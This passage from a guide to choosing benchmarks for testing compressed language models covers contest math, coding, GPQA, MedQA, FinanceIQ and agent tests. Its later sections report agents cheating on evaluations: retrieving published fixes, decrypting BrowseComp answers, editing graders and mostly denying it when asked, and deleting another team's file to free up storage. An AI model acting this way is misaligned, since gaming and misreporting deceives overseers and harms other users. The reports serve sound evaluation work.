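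FrontierMath is a poor choice for most compression studies. Its problems are private, which makes them less likely to leak, but Balunovic and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify the results and that some organizations have had privileged access. They also think its difficulty makes it hard to track the progress of open models. It is more useful for interpreting claims about frontier models than for testing a model on one's own servers.

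For coding, *LiveCodeBench Pro* fixes several of LiveCodeBench's weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues take problems from Codeforces and the leading college and high-school competitions, and leave out LeetCode, which they consider easier and more prone to contamination. They collect each problem during the contest, before solutions appear online, and grade programs with the organizers' full set of test cases. The first version had 584 problems. These changes also make the benchmark harder. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 33.8% of the easy problems and 2.8% of the medium ones, so a much smaller model could score too close to zero to be worth testing.

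Going back to an older, easier coding test is risky. Jain and colleagues found that a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with extra test cases, but only 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. They suspect many open models have overfitted to HumanEval, meaning their training fits its style of problem too closely.

| Test | When it is the better choice |
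|---|---|
| Latest AIME and HMMT | The original is a small or medium-sized model that scores well below 90% on them |
| Several contests combined, including CMIMC | The original is close to the top on AIME, or 30 problems are too few |
| ArXivMath | The original solves nearly all contest problems |
| ArXivLean | The compressed model will have to write formal proofs |
| LiveCodeBench, problems after the cutoff | The original is a small or medium-sized model and the job is to write short programs |
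| *LiveCodeBench Pro* | The original is a stronger model, or special cases and efficiency matter |

Combining contests is often the easiest way to improve a mathematics test. AIME, HMMT, CMIMC and BRUMO, a contest from Brown University, had 130 final-answer problems between them in 2025. Balunovic and colleagues found that models ranked similarly on AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, with correlations above 80%, so treating these three as one larger test of contest mathematics is reasonable.

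The company that wants to run DeepSeek-R1 on one server could use the 2025 and 2026 editions of these contests, which all took place after R1's release. To test its main claim, which is about short programs, it could combine LiveCodeBench problems published after January 2025 with new easy problems from *LiveCodeBench Pro*.

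## Choose the science, medicine and finance tests

GPQA, the USMLE questions and FinanceIQ are multiple-choice, while the mathematics and coding tests require a model to produce its own answer. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but a model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the answer, so a compressed model may have lost more knowledge than its score shows. Language is a further complication with FinanceIQ, which is in Chinese, while the other tests in the example suite are in English.

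### How experts wrote and checked GPQA

GPQA's developers paid people who had a PhD or were working toward one to write questions in their own fields. Another expert in the field tried each question, the writer could then revise it, and a second expert tried it after that. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried it, with unrestricted use of the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA to study models' reasoning, reports that the experts got 65% right and the non-experts got 34%, although the non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

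The Main set has 448 questions, and the Diamond set, which most people report, contains 198 of them. A question qualified for Diamond if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. In addition, at most one of the three non-experts could have answered it correctly. Anyone who takes calibration examples from the Main set, as Dong and colleagues did, may therefore pick Diamond test questions.

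The PhD experts' 65% is their score on all the questions GPQA's developers collected, before any filtering, as one of GPQA's authors explains in a post on an NYU site. People often mistake it for a score on the Diamond questions, which is how Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, presents it. The Diamond questions are mostly ones that both experts got right, so those experts would score close to 100% on them by design. New experts would probably do worse, but the 65% is not evidence that DeepSeek-R1, which scored 70.91% on Diamond, knows more science than people with PhDs.

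### Faulty questions and current scores

When an expert disagrees with a question's writer, either may be wrong. The NYU post uses these disagreements to estimate how many questions are faulty. Experts disagreed with the writer 35% of the time, but in a quarter of those cases they described a mistake of their own, so up to 26% of the original questions may be faulty. The Diamond filter should have removed most of the faulty ones, though one could pass if the experts chose the intended answer for the wrong reason.

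A faulty question can still have a predictable answer. The post discusses a physics question with incorrect wording and an error in one formula. The first expert to check it still agreed with the writer and pointed out that a solver could find the answer by eliminating the options that failed certain mathematical conditions.

Later checks of Diamond found only a few suspicious questions. Experts rechecked the set for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a dataset of correct and deliberately flawed solutions. They disagreed with the original writers on seven of the 198 questions, which the researchers marked as unreliable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a statistical method to 165 Diamond questions and flagged six. On these, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on an option that the answer key marks as wrong. The key may be mistaken,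 but a well-designed trap would produce the same pattern.

A model that missed the seven unreliable questions and got all the others right would score 96.5%. GPT-6 Astra has reached 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis, whereas GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. The top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) was 95.45% in September, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

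DeepSeek-R1 scores 70.91%, which leaves plenty of room to detect damage from compression, and a few faulty questions matter little at that level. For other models, a tester should run the uncompressed version before deciding whether to use the test, because a model's size doesn't reliably predict its score. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT OSS 20B scores 68.94%, while the only slightly larger Qwen 3.8 27B scores 88.89%.

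Stronger models need a replacement for GPQA. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that a new reasoning test has to give up at least one convenience of the classic format, such as short tasks, text-only questions or easy grading. Two of the newer science tests that Artificial Analysis runs do this. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems, which models solve using a code tool. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that models carry out in a terminal. Both tests are small, and a compressed open model might fail almost everything on them. Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions across many fields, keeps the classic format and is probably the easier replacement.

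### What the answer options give away

A simple way to find out how much the options reveal is to remove the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It did much better than guessing on several popular tests:

| Test | Accuracy without the question | Accuracy from guessing |
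|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |

MMLU covers 57 subjects and includes questions from human exams such as the USMLE. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with extra wrong options written by GPT-4-Turbo. SuperGPQA is a larger test inspired by GPQA, and its developers also used language models to help build it. Wrong options written by a language model seem to be easier to spot. GPQA's developers took steps to avoid clues that give away wrong options, so this problem is probably smaller for GPQA Diamond.

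The experiment shows that the options contain clues, but a model taking the test normally may not use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) introduced 820 commonsense questions built to catch models that rely on such clues even when they can see the question. It tested 12 models and found no sign that any of them did.

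A model that answers a multiple-choice question without seeing the question itself may still be using real knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 newer models only the answer options and studied the reasoning they wrote. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science.

Some of the reasoning was shallow. One question asked which object could demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the answer choices, "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", and correctly picked the car engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. This shortcut stopped working when the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove.

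Often, however, the models guessed what the question was and then answered it. In the ARC examples where they tried this, their guess matched the original question 83% of the time when they chose the right option and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. They could have remembered some questions from training, but an earlier study, *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024), found no evidence that memorization alone explains such results.

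Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured the help that a model gets from options when it can also see the question. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and compared multiple-choice accuracy with accuracy on free answers. Some difference is normal, because a model can guess when it has options. They therefore calculated what they call exploitation:

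E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy with free-text answers, and k is the number of options. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options. With four options, guessing at random on the other 40% would raise its score to 70%. If it scores 78%, exploitation is the extra 8 percentage points.

When large models could reason after seeing the options, they often scored much higher on multiple choice than their free answers would predict. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-answer performance when models had to reason before seeing the options and then choose one immediately. This method doesn't work for reasoning models, because they start reasoning again once they see the options.

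For a compression study, the main problem is that options can make a loss of knowledge look smaller. Suppose the original knows the answers to 80% of the questions and the compressed model to only 60%. The effect on the scores depends on how well both models guess when they don't know:

| Format | Original | Compressed | Loss in points | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers | 80% | 60% | 20 | 75% |
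| Four options, random guesses | 85% | 70% | 15 | 82% |
| Four options, after ruling out two wrong ones | 90% | 80% | 10 | 89% |

The last format hides half the loss. A hospital or laboratory whose users ask open questions would see all 20 points of it.

The order of the options can also affect the score, because some models choose options in certain positions more often. A tester can check for this by asking each question several times with the options in a different order each time. A model that can answer the question should choose the same answer each time, whatever its letter. Vals AI's two published prompts both contain the GPQA question about telling two quantum states apart, but the correct answer, 10⁻⁴ eV, is option C in one and option D in the other. If compression made a model choose option A more often, a fixed order could raise or lower its score, depending on how often A was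 correct.

Asking the model to write its own answer instead of choosing an option removes both problems. Chandak and colleagues recommend having a second language model judge whether that answer means the same as the correct one. They tested this on difficult mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the second model's judgments agreed with the program's at 0.97, even when the second model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Agreement for multiple choice was 0.26, mostly because the tested model chose the right option on problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options.

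Chandak and colleagues also found that on GPQA Diamond, where people had to grade the free answers, matching agreed with the human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other. But some questions make no sense without their options. The one about quantum states asks which of four energies would work, and infinitely many others would work too. A tester has to remove or rewrite such questions, then test the original and compressed models on the same set with the same matching model.

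### What a medical exam question covers

Jin and colleagues collected the MedQA questions from real and practice exams freely available online, so a recent model may well have trained on some of them. To comply with fair-use law, they shuffled each question's five options and deleted a wrong one at random, which raised the expected score from guessing from 20% to 25%.

In a sample of 100 American questions, 98 described a patient. One describes a 57-year-old man with growing weakness on his right side. His forearm is wasting and its reflexes are weak, while his leg is stiff with an abnormal reflex, and several relatives have had muscle or joint problems. The question asks what is most likely associated with the cause. To answer it, a model has to identify ALS, a disease of the nerves that control muscles, infer that this case may be inherited, and connect it to mutations in the SOD1 gene,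 which can cause inherited ALS.

This takes medical knowledge and several steps of reasoning, but someone has already interviewed and examined the man and chosen which facts to include. A clinician has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and whether a patient can safely wait, often without enough information for a diagnosis. The clinician also sees how the patient responds and may have to change the plan, while the exam question ends after one decision. Compression could damage these skills without affecting the MedQA score much.

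In the comparison by Alaa and colleagues, exam scores had almost no relation to performance on patient records, so the difference can be large. Their models read physicians' notes. Patients who use a model themselves also have to describe their symptoms, understand the reply and decide whether to follow it. A model that would diagnose a heart attack from a complete description may miss it when someone mentions only an upset stomach, unless it asks about other symptoms.

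A company that wants patients to use its compressed model would need to test this directly. It could randomly assign volunteers to work through written scenarios with the original model, the compressed model or their usual sources of information, then compare how often each group chooses the right level of care, such as calling an ambulance or waiting for an appointment. Giving the same scenarios directly to the models would show whether any drop in correct choices comes from the compressed model's medical knowledge or from its conversations with volunteers.

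Altering the exam questions is a much easier check. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with a version of "none of the above". Suppose this replaces the correct answer, chlamydia, in the MedQA question about pain on urination. A model that reached the diagnosis without relying on the options should choose "none of the above", but one that selects the least bad option may choose another disease.

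If the new option always replaced the correct answer, a model could learn to choose it every time. The researchers therefore replaced the correct answer in only a quarter of four-option questions and a wrong answer in the rest. This reduced how much the options helped models and narrowed the gap between reasoning models and others. The researchers tested models on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, but not on MedQA. A tester could alter MedQA the same way and see whether the compressed model's score drops more than the original's.

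MedQA has less room than GPQA to show damage to DeepSeek-R1. The original model scores 92.66%, missing only about 93 of the 1,273 questions, and some of those misses may be due to flawed questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* project screens MedQA and other tests, using models' answers to find ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys for experts to review.

### Medical tests with conversations and records

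Several newer tests are closer to what users want from a medical model. These are among the ones that Artificial Analysis runs:

| Test | What the model works on | What it adds to MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations, on subjects from emergency referrals to global health | Advice in the model's own words |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 conversations with clinicians about consultations, writing and research | Help for people with medical training |
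| MLCR-AA | Long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance reviewers read | Combining facts from many documents |

OpenAI developed both HealthBench tests. Physicians wrote their rubrics, which list what a good response should include or avoid. A rubric could, for example, give points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and deduct them for recommending a dangerous drug. Scoring this way can therefore reveal when a compressed model still gives the right diagnosis but leaves out a needed warning.

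The disadvantage is that physicians can't read thousands of long responses, so a language model normally has to apply the rubric, and length or style may influence its grading. If compression makes responses shorter, the score could fall even if the advice is just as safe. A physician should read a sample of the responses that lost points, without knowing which model wrote them.

*Medmarks* (2026) is an open-source suite of medical tests, useful for running several on one's own servers. It still includes the American part of MedQA, and MedMCQA. Both are reasonable tests for an equivalence claim, because multiple-choice questions take little compute and can reveal a large loss of medical knowledge. For a model that will talk to patients, though, HealthBench is the better main test, and MedQA can serve as a quick check.

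### FinanceIQ and other finance tests

FinanceIQ comes from Du Xiaoman, a Chinese financial-technology company. Its questions follow China's professional qualifications in fields such as accounting, banking, insurance and tax. Dong and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions, which is enough to detect large changes. They published the random seed, 42, so other researchers can try to draw the same sample.

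The CFA exams, which investment analysts around the world take in English, focus on valuing companies and managing portfolios, and the highest level includes written answers. FinanceIQ covers a wider range of jobs but depends more on Chinese rules. A model that knows how to value a bond could still get a question about Chinese tax law wrong, so a bank in London or New York learns little from FinanceIQ about how well a model would do the bank's work.

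Both kinds of exam give the model the facts it needs to apply its knowledge. Financial analysts usually have to find such facts first, for example in an annual report with hundreds of pages and complicated tables. They may also need a spreadsheet or a database, and a small error early on can make the final figure wrong.

*DAYJOB*, a test from Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, shows how much harder such work can be. Its tax version gives a model client records to investigate, including for problems the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it earns 95% of the points on a rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time, and V4.1 Flash, a recent small DeepSeek model, passes 1.2%. A compressed DeepSeek-R1 would probably score too close to zero for a useful comparison. Someone compressing a model for this kind of work could use the same tasks but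 compare the average share of rubric points instead of the pass rate.

### Whether DeepSeek-R1 lost finance or Chinese

In the example study, Dong and colleagues removed half of DeepSeek-R1's experts for all six domains at once. The largest loss was on FinanceIQ, where the score fell from 82.1% to 57.95%. The USMLE score fell only slightly, from 92.66% to 91.20%.

The higher starting score on USMLE, the medical test, explains little of why the FinanceIQ score fell further. In the simple exam model that relates ability to the chance of solving a problem, the USMLE result corresponds to a drop in ability of about 0.2, and the FinanceIQ result to a drop of 1.2. A drop of about 0.2 would have left the FinanceIQ score at about 79%.

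FinanceIQ is the only one of the eight tests in Chinese. The paper doesn't mention this, although it cites FinanceIQ to an article about a Chinese financial chat model. The pruned model may have scored worse on FinanceIQ because its Chinese got worse, and it may have kept most of what it knew about finance. This is only a hypothesis, but if it's right, the model may also give bad medical advice in Chinese, and a bank that works in English may have nothing to worry about.

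The way the researchers chose the experts makes the hypothesis plausible. Of the six sets of calibration examples, only the finance set was in Chinese. Experts that matter mainly for Chinese would have scored well only in that set, but so would experts that matter only for finance.

The study's other results don't settle the question. These are DeepSeek-R1's scores when the researchers pruned it with different examples:

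| Examples used to choose the 128 experts | FinanceIQ | USMLE |
|---|---|---|
| None (full model, 256 experts) | 82.10% | 92.66% |
| Same domain as the test | 78.80% | 91.67% |
| All six domains | 57.95% | 91.20% |
| Science only | 57.50% | 75.88% |
| Mathematics only | 58.20% | 46.43% |

Including finance examples in the mixed set apparently did not improve the FinanceIQ score, since pruning for mathematics or science alone gave nearly the same result. Including medical examples raised the USMLE score a lot. Pruning may have removed Chinese-language experts and kept those that served the five sets of English examples, but the results of pruning for mathematics are evidence against this as the main cause. That version was pruned using only English examples, and it lost 46 points on the English medical test and 24 on the Chinese finance test. If a lack of Chinese examples were the main problem,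 the score on the Chinese test should have fallen more.

Both explanations are less certain because the FinanceIQ score of DeepSeek-V3-0324, the study's non-reasoning model, rose from 64.22% to 72.26% after mixed pruning. Losing finance or Chinese experts may therefore seriously lower scores only when a model has to write long reasoning. Some of R1's loss may also come from responses in which the harness couldn't extract an answer, so a tester should count those separately.

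To tell finance and Chinese apart, a tester needs to vary the subject and the language independently:

| | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | FinanceIQ | USMLE questions translated into Chinese |
| **English** | FinanceIQ translated into English | USMLE questions |

Both models should answer all four sets. Bilingual specialists should check the translations, since a mistranslated legal or medical term could make a question unanswerable. The loss in each cell is the original's score minus the pruned model's. Dong and colleagues have already measured two of the losses, 24.15 points for Chinese finance and 1.46 for English medicine. The other two would distinguish the explanations:

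| What pruning damaged | Expected loss on English finance | Expected loss on Chinese medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | About 24 points | About 1 point |
| Chinese | About 1 point | About 24 points |
| Only finance in Chinese | About 1 point | About 1 point |

Pruning might also have damaged the model's abilities in both finance and Chinese. If the two effects add up, the two missing losses should total about 25.6 points, the same as the two known ones (24.15 + 1.46). A much smaller total would mean that the damage is specific to the combination, for example because the model learned about Chinese tax law mostly from Chinese texts. The effect is so large that a few hundred questions in each cell would probably be enough to detect it.

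MedQA also has a test set of 3,426 questions from mainland China's medical exams, which is more useful as a second check on the translated questions than as a substitute for them. It needs no translation, but 75% of a sample of its questions asked for a single fact, compared with 2% of the American ones. If the pruned model did worse on the Chinese set, either the language or the type of question could be responsible. A large drop in score on both the Chinese set and the translated questions would be hard to blame on bad translation.

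If the results suggest that Chinese is the problem, the tester can try to repair the model by translating some of the medical and science calibration examples into Chinese and pruning again, while keeping the finance examples the same. If the FinanceIQ score then rises by much more than it normally varies between runs, the lack of Chinese examples probably contributed to the loss.

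## Choose the agent tasks

In an agent test, a model gets some tools and a goal, which it works toward in many steps. Running a command or clicking a button changes what the model sees next and may also change the environment, for example by deleting a file. When the model stops, a checker usually inspects the environment. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent tells a customer it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation is in the database.

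Small losses in accuracy can add up over many steps. Suppose a task takes eight steps and a single wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 66% of such tasks, while a model at 93% completes 56%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but compression could damage that skill too. An agent test may reveal damage that a test with short answers would miss, but its score depends more on things other than the model, such as the checker, the internet connection and the computer's memory.

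### One operating-system task

One of AgentBench's example tasks is to "recursively set all directory files to read-only, excluding mine." The harness starts a fresh Linux container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. A script then prepares the container, in this case probably by creating files that belong to different users.

The model reads the instruction and one solved example. In each round, it writes a short thought and chooses one of three actions: run commands, submit an answer or declare the task finished. For this task, it might list the files and their owners, change the permissions on everyone else's files, list them again to check, and declare the task finished. The harness runs a series of checking scripts, and the model passes only if all of them succeed. It also fails if it runs out of rounds.

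The checker has to test both halves of the instruction. If it tested only whether other people's files were read-only, it would also pass a model that locked the user's own files.

About half of the tasks come from people, including some based on popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. GPT-4 generated most of the others, and Liu and colleagues kept only those whose reference solution passed the checker. The checker therefore accepts at least one correct solution, but it may also accept wrong ones.

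### What the example study's agent score covers

These are all of AgentBench's environments:

| Environment | What the model does | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Types commands into a Linux shell | 144 |
| Database | Reads and edits tables with SQL | 300 |
| Knowledge graph | Answers questions by following links between facts | 150 |
| Card game | Plays a turn-based battle against another program | 20 |
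| Lateral thinking puzzles | Solves a riddle by asking yes-or-no questions | 50 |
| Household | Finds and moves objects in a simulated home | 50 |
| Web shopping | Finds and buys a product that fits a description | 200 |
| Web browsing | Chooses the next action on a saved web page | 177 |

Dong and colleagues used only the first, so "agent ability" in their study means the ability to do short tasks in a Linux shell. That ability is a poor guide to performance in the other environments. When Liu and colleagues tested models in 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo beat Claude 2 on the operating-system tasks, 32.6% to 18.1%, but Claude 2 won on the household tasks, 54% to 16%.

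The shell tasks measure something LiveCodeBench misses. When Dong and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1 using only coding examples, the model kept nearly all of its LiveCodeBench score, but its shell-task score fell from 40.51% to 15.97%. Pruning with agent examples left the shell-task score at 37.92%, and pruning for all six domains left it at 34.17%.

The full DeepSeek-R1's 40.51% is surprisingly low, given that GPT-4 scored 42.4% in 2023 and R1 is much better at programming. The two studies used different settings, but something other than skill with the shell may be limiting R1's score, such as the eight-round limit, the required response format or faulty tasks.

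A tester should record how each attempt ended. Across the models that Liu and colleagues tested, 75% of the operating-system attempts ended normally, with a right or wrong result, and 24% ran out of rounds. In the database environment, 53% of attempts ended because the model's response had the wrong format. If a compressed model fails mostly because it formats its responses wrongly, a better prompt or a more tolerant harness may recover much of the lost score.

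### Faulty checkers and impossible tasks

Faulty tasks can be common even in a popular test such as SWE-bench Pro. In each task, the model has to change a real software project, and its code has to pass new tests for the change without breaking anything that already worked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Investigator agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, and experienced software engineers judged 249 of the same 286 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its earlier advice to use the test.

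Some faults make correct solutions fail. A hidden test may require a detail that the task description never mentions, or the description may contradict the test. Other tests cover so little of the requested change that incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers found to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

Both kinds of fault can hide damage from compression. If every model fails 30% of the tasks because those tasks are faulty, a 10-point loss on the rest appears as a 7-point loss overall. Tests with low coverage can also hide a loss, as LiveCodeBench's weak test cases do.

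Faults can also make a strong model look weak. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The benchmark's grader marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks involved random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness.

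Frontier models have reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI considers only about 70% of the tasks sound, so the models must be passing some of the broken ones. They pass some because the tests are weak. They probably pass others by finding the project's original fix and copying the details that an overly strict test requires.

### Answers the model can look up

Most SWE-bench Pro tasks come from public software projects, so the original fix is often online. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task using information it was not supposed to have. This can happen even if the model never saw the answer in training.

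To measure how often this happens, Cursor, which makes a code editor, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, 2026). In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, but sometimes in the project's version history, which contained later changes.

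Cursor then removed the version history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages. The model's score fell by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. It had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%), so it can apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Some of the drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation.

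Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and promotes its own private coding test, so it benefits from doubts about public tests. But Composer's score fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes the result more credible.

Looking up fixes online can seriously distort a comparison between two models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access and by 6.0 points without it. If compression made a model worse at finding fixes online, its score in an open environment could fall even if it programmed just as well. Sealing the environment for both models avoids this problem.

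A test of web research, though, requires web access. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, the model sometimes recognized the test, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Testers can block known copies of the test and check the full record of what the model wrote and did.

### Other kinds of cheating

An agent can also cheat by editing the tests that grade it or by breaking a rule of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for such cheating in five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The institute used a language model to search the transcripts, and it describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor can miss some cases.

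Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The AI security company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared storage. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that one agent did this by deleting a large file that another team was still using. A checker that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

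Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%. Since rates can differ this much between models from the same company, a tester should measure cheating separately for the original and the compressed model. Compression might make a model cheat more, because it can no longer solve the task properly, or less, because it has become worse at finding shortcuts.

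Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a practical way to detect copied answers. A language model reads the transcript of every passing attempt, along with the task, its tests and its reference solution. It may flag an attempt for copying a published answer, but not for reading a library's documentation. Flagged attempts score zero, and the company reports how many there were. A tester who uses this method should also read some of the transcripts, because the language model can make mistakes.

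### How computing resources change the score

Even with a good checker and no cheating, the same model can score differently on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do technical jobs through a command line. The company kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources available to each container.

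With the recommended memory as a strict limit, infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of attempts to fail, often when a brief spike in memory use made the system shut down the container. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced these errors to 2.1% but did not clearly raise the score, probably because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Removing the limit reduced the errors to 0.5% and raised the score by almost another 4 points, for a total gain of 6 points over the strict setting. With more memory, the agents could use methods that had been impossible before. In one task, some models began by installing several large data-analysis packages, which used up all the memory under the strict limit. A model could also solve the task by writing the mathematics itself, which needed much less memory.

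Other tests may be less sensitive to memory. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic tested only its own models, so the size of the effect for DeepSeek-R1 is unknown. It advises skepticism about leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the setups match. Three points is also the largest loss that the company in the earlier example would accept.

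These experiments changed the machine that runs the agent's commands, whereas compression usually changes the one that runs the model, which affects the score when a task has a time limit. Dong and colleagues' 2.99-fold gain in throughput is for two servers that each run a copy of the pruned model, compared with two servers running the full model. One server with the pruned model therefore handles about 1.5 times as many tokens per second as two servers with the full model.

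Suppose a task has a 30-minute limit and the full model takes one minute per step, so it has time for 30 steps. A pruned model that is 1.5 times as fast has time for 45. If the task needs 40 steps of trial and error, the pruned model could complete it while the full model runs out of time, and would score higher only because it is faster. A compressed model can also score lower because it takes longer, either because someone runs it on a cheaper, slower chip or because compression makes its reasoning longer.

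AgentBench avoids this problem by limiting rounds instead of time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has an eight-hour limit per task, which frontier models rarely reach, according to Terminal-Bench. But Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A large reasoning model on a single server could also run out of time.

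To compare ability, a tester should give the original and compressed models identical containers, the same limit on rounds or tokens, and enough time that neither runs out. The containers should run on a separate machine from the model, because the original may leave them less memory than the compressed version does. If users will face a deadline, the tester can repeat the comparison with that deadline on the hardware the company plans to use, and report those results separately.

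### Current agent tests

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) still uses AgentBench, and *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) has similar database, operating-system and knowledge-graph environments. Most newer tests concentrate on one kind of work:

| Test | What the model works on | How it is graded | Main drawback for a compression study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 command-line tasks in areas such as machine learning, security and scientific computing | Test scripts | May be too hard for older or smaller open models |
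| τ²-bench | Customer service, for example for shops and airlines | Checks of the final records and the conversation | The simulated customer adds variation |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks that change real software projects | New and existing software tests | Many broken tasks, and fixes that are available online |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to real software projects | Tests and a rubric for whether a maintainer would accept the change | The tasks are not public |
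| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 124 questions about how a project's code works | A language model applies a rubric, and every item must pass | Errors by the language model can affect the result |

In τ²-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while using its tools. *Aegis* (2025) describes one such environment, for an airline, with databases of users, reservations and flights and tools for searching and changing bookings. A checker can be too rigid for these tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the customer.

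WebArena tests agents in browsers, and OSWorld tests them in desktop programs. Both check the underlying result, such as whether an order exists, and not just whether a confirmation page appeared. Tasks that depend on screenshots don't suit DeepSeek-R1, which reads only text.

Agent tests also change quickly. Artificial Analysis' index went through eight versions between May and November 2026, and the second dropped SWE-bench Pro. Terminal-Bench's version numbers show which results remain comparable. Testers have to run the models again when the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, but only need to regrade the saved results when the second changes, as from 4.0 to 4.1. A published score for the original model is therefore useful only if the compressed model is tested on the same version, and even then the two tests may have run on different machines.

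Models can attempt different tasks even within one version of a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a task won't run for one of the two models being compared, the tester should leave it out for both.

### How to choose

The tasks should use the same tools as the intended job. A company that wants an agent to manage servers could start with AgentBench's operating-system tasks and add Terminal-Bench if the original, uncompressed model can solve some of its tasks. For customer service, τ²-bench is a closer match. A company can also write its own tasks, and Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 based on real failures. That may be enough to find serious damage from compression, but not to rule out a loss of a few points.

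As with the other tests, the tester should run the original model first to make sure its score has room to fall. If the original always fails a task, the task may be broken or too hard. If a reference solution passes the checker, the task is more likely too hard than broken. The tester should also try an agent that does nothing and a few deliberately incomplete solutions. If any of these pass, the checker is too weak.

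Repeated runs matter more when the test is small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Repeating each task also shows how consistent a model is. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task, it succeeds three times in a row on 42% of them. At 70%, this falls to 34%, so a customer who relies on the agent every day may notice even a five-point drop in the average.

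The company that wants DeepSeek-R1 to write short programs doesn't need an agent test, because its claim covers only a single attempt without tools. If it later lets the model run and correct its own programs, it should test that separately, in a sealed container and with the same number of rounds for both versions.

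## Keep the data used for compression apart from the tests

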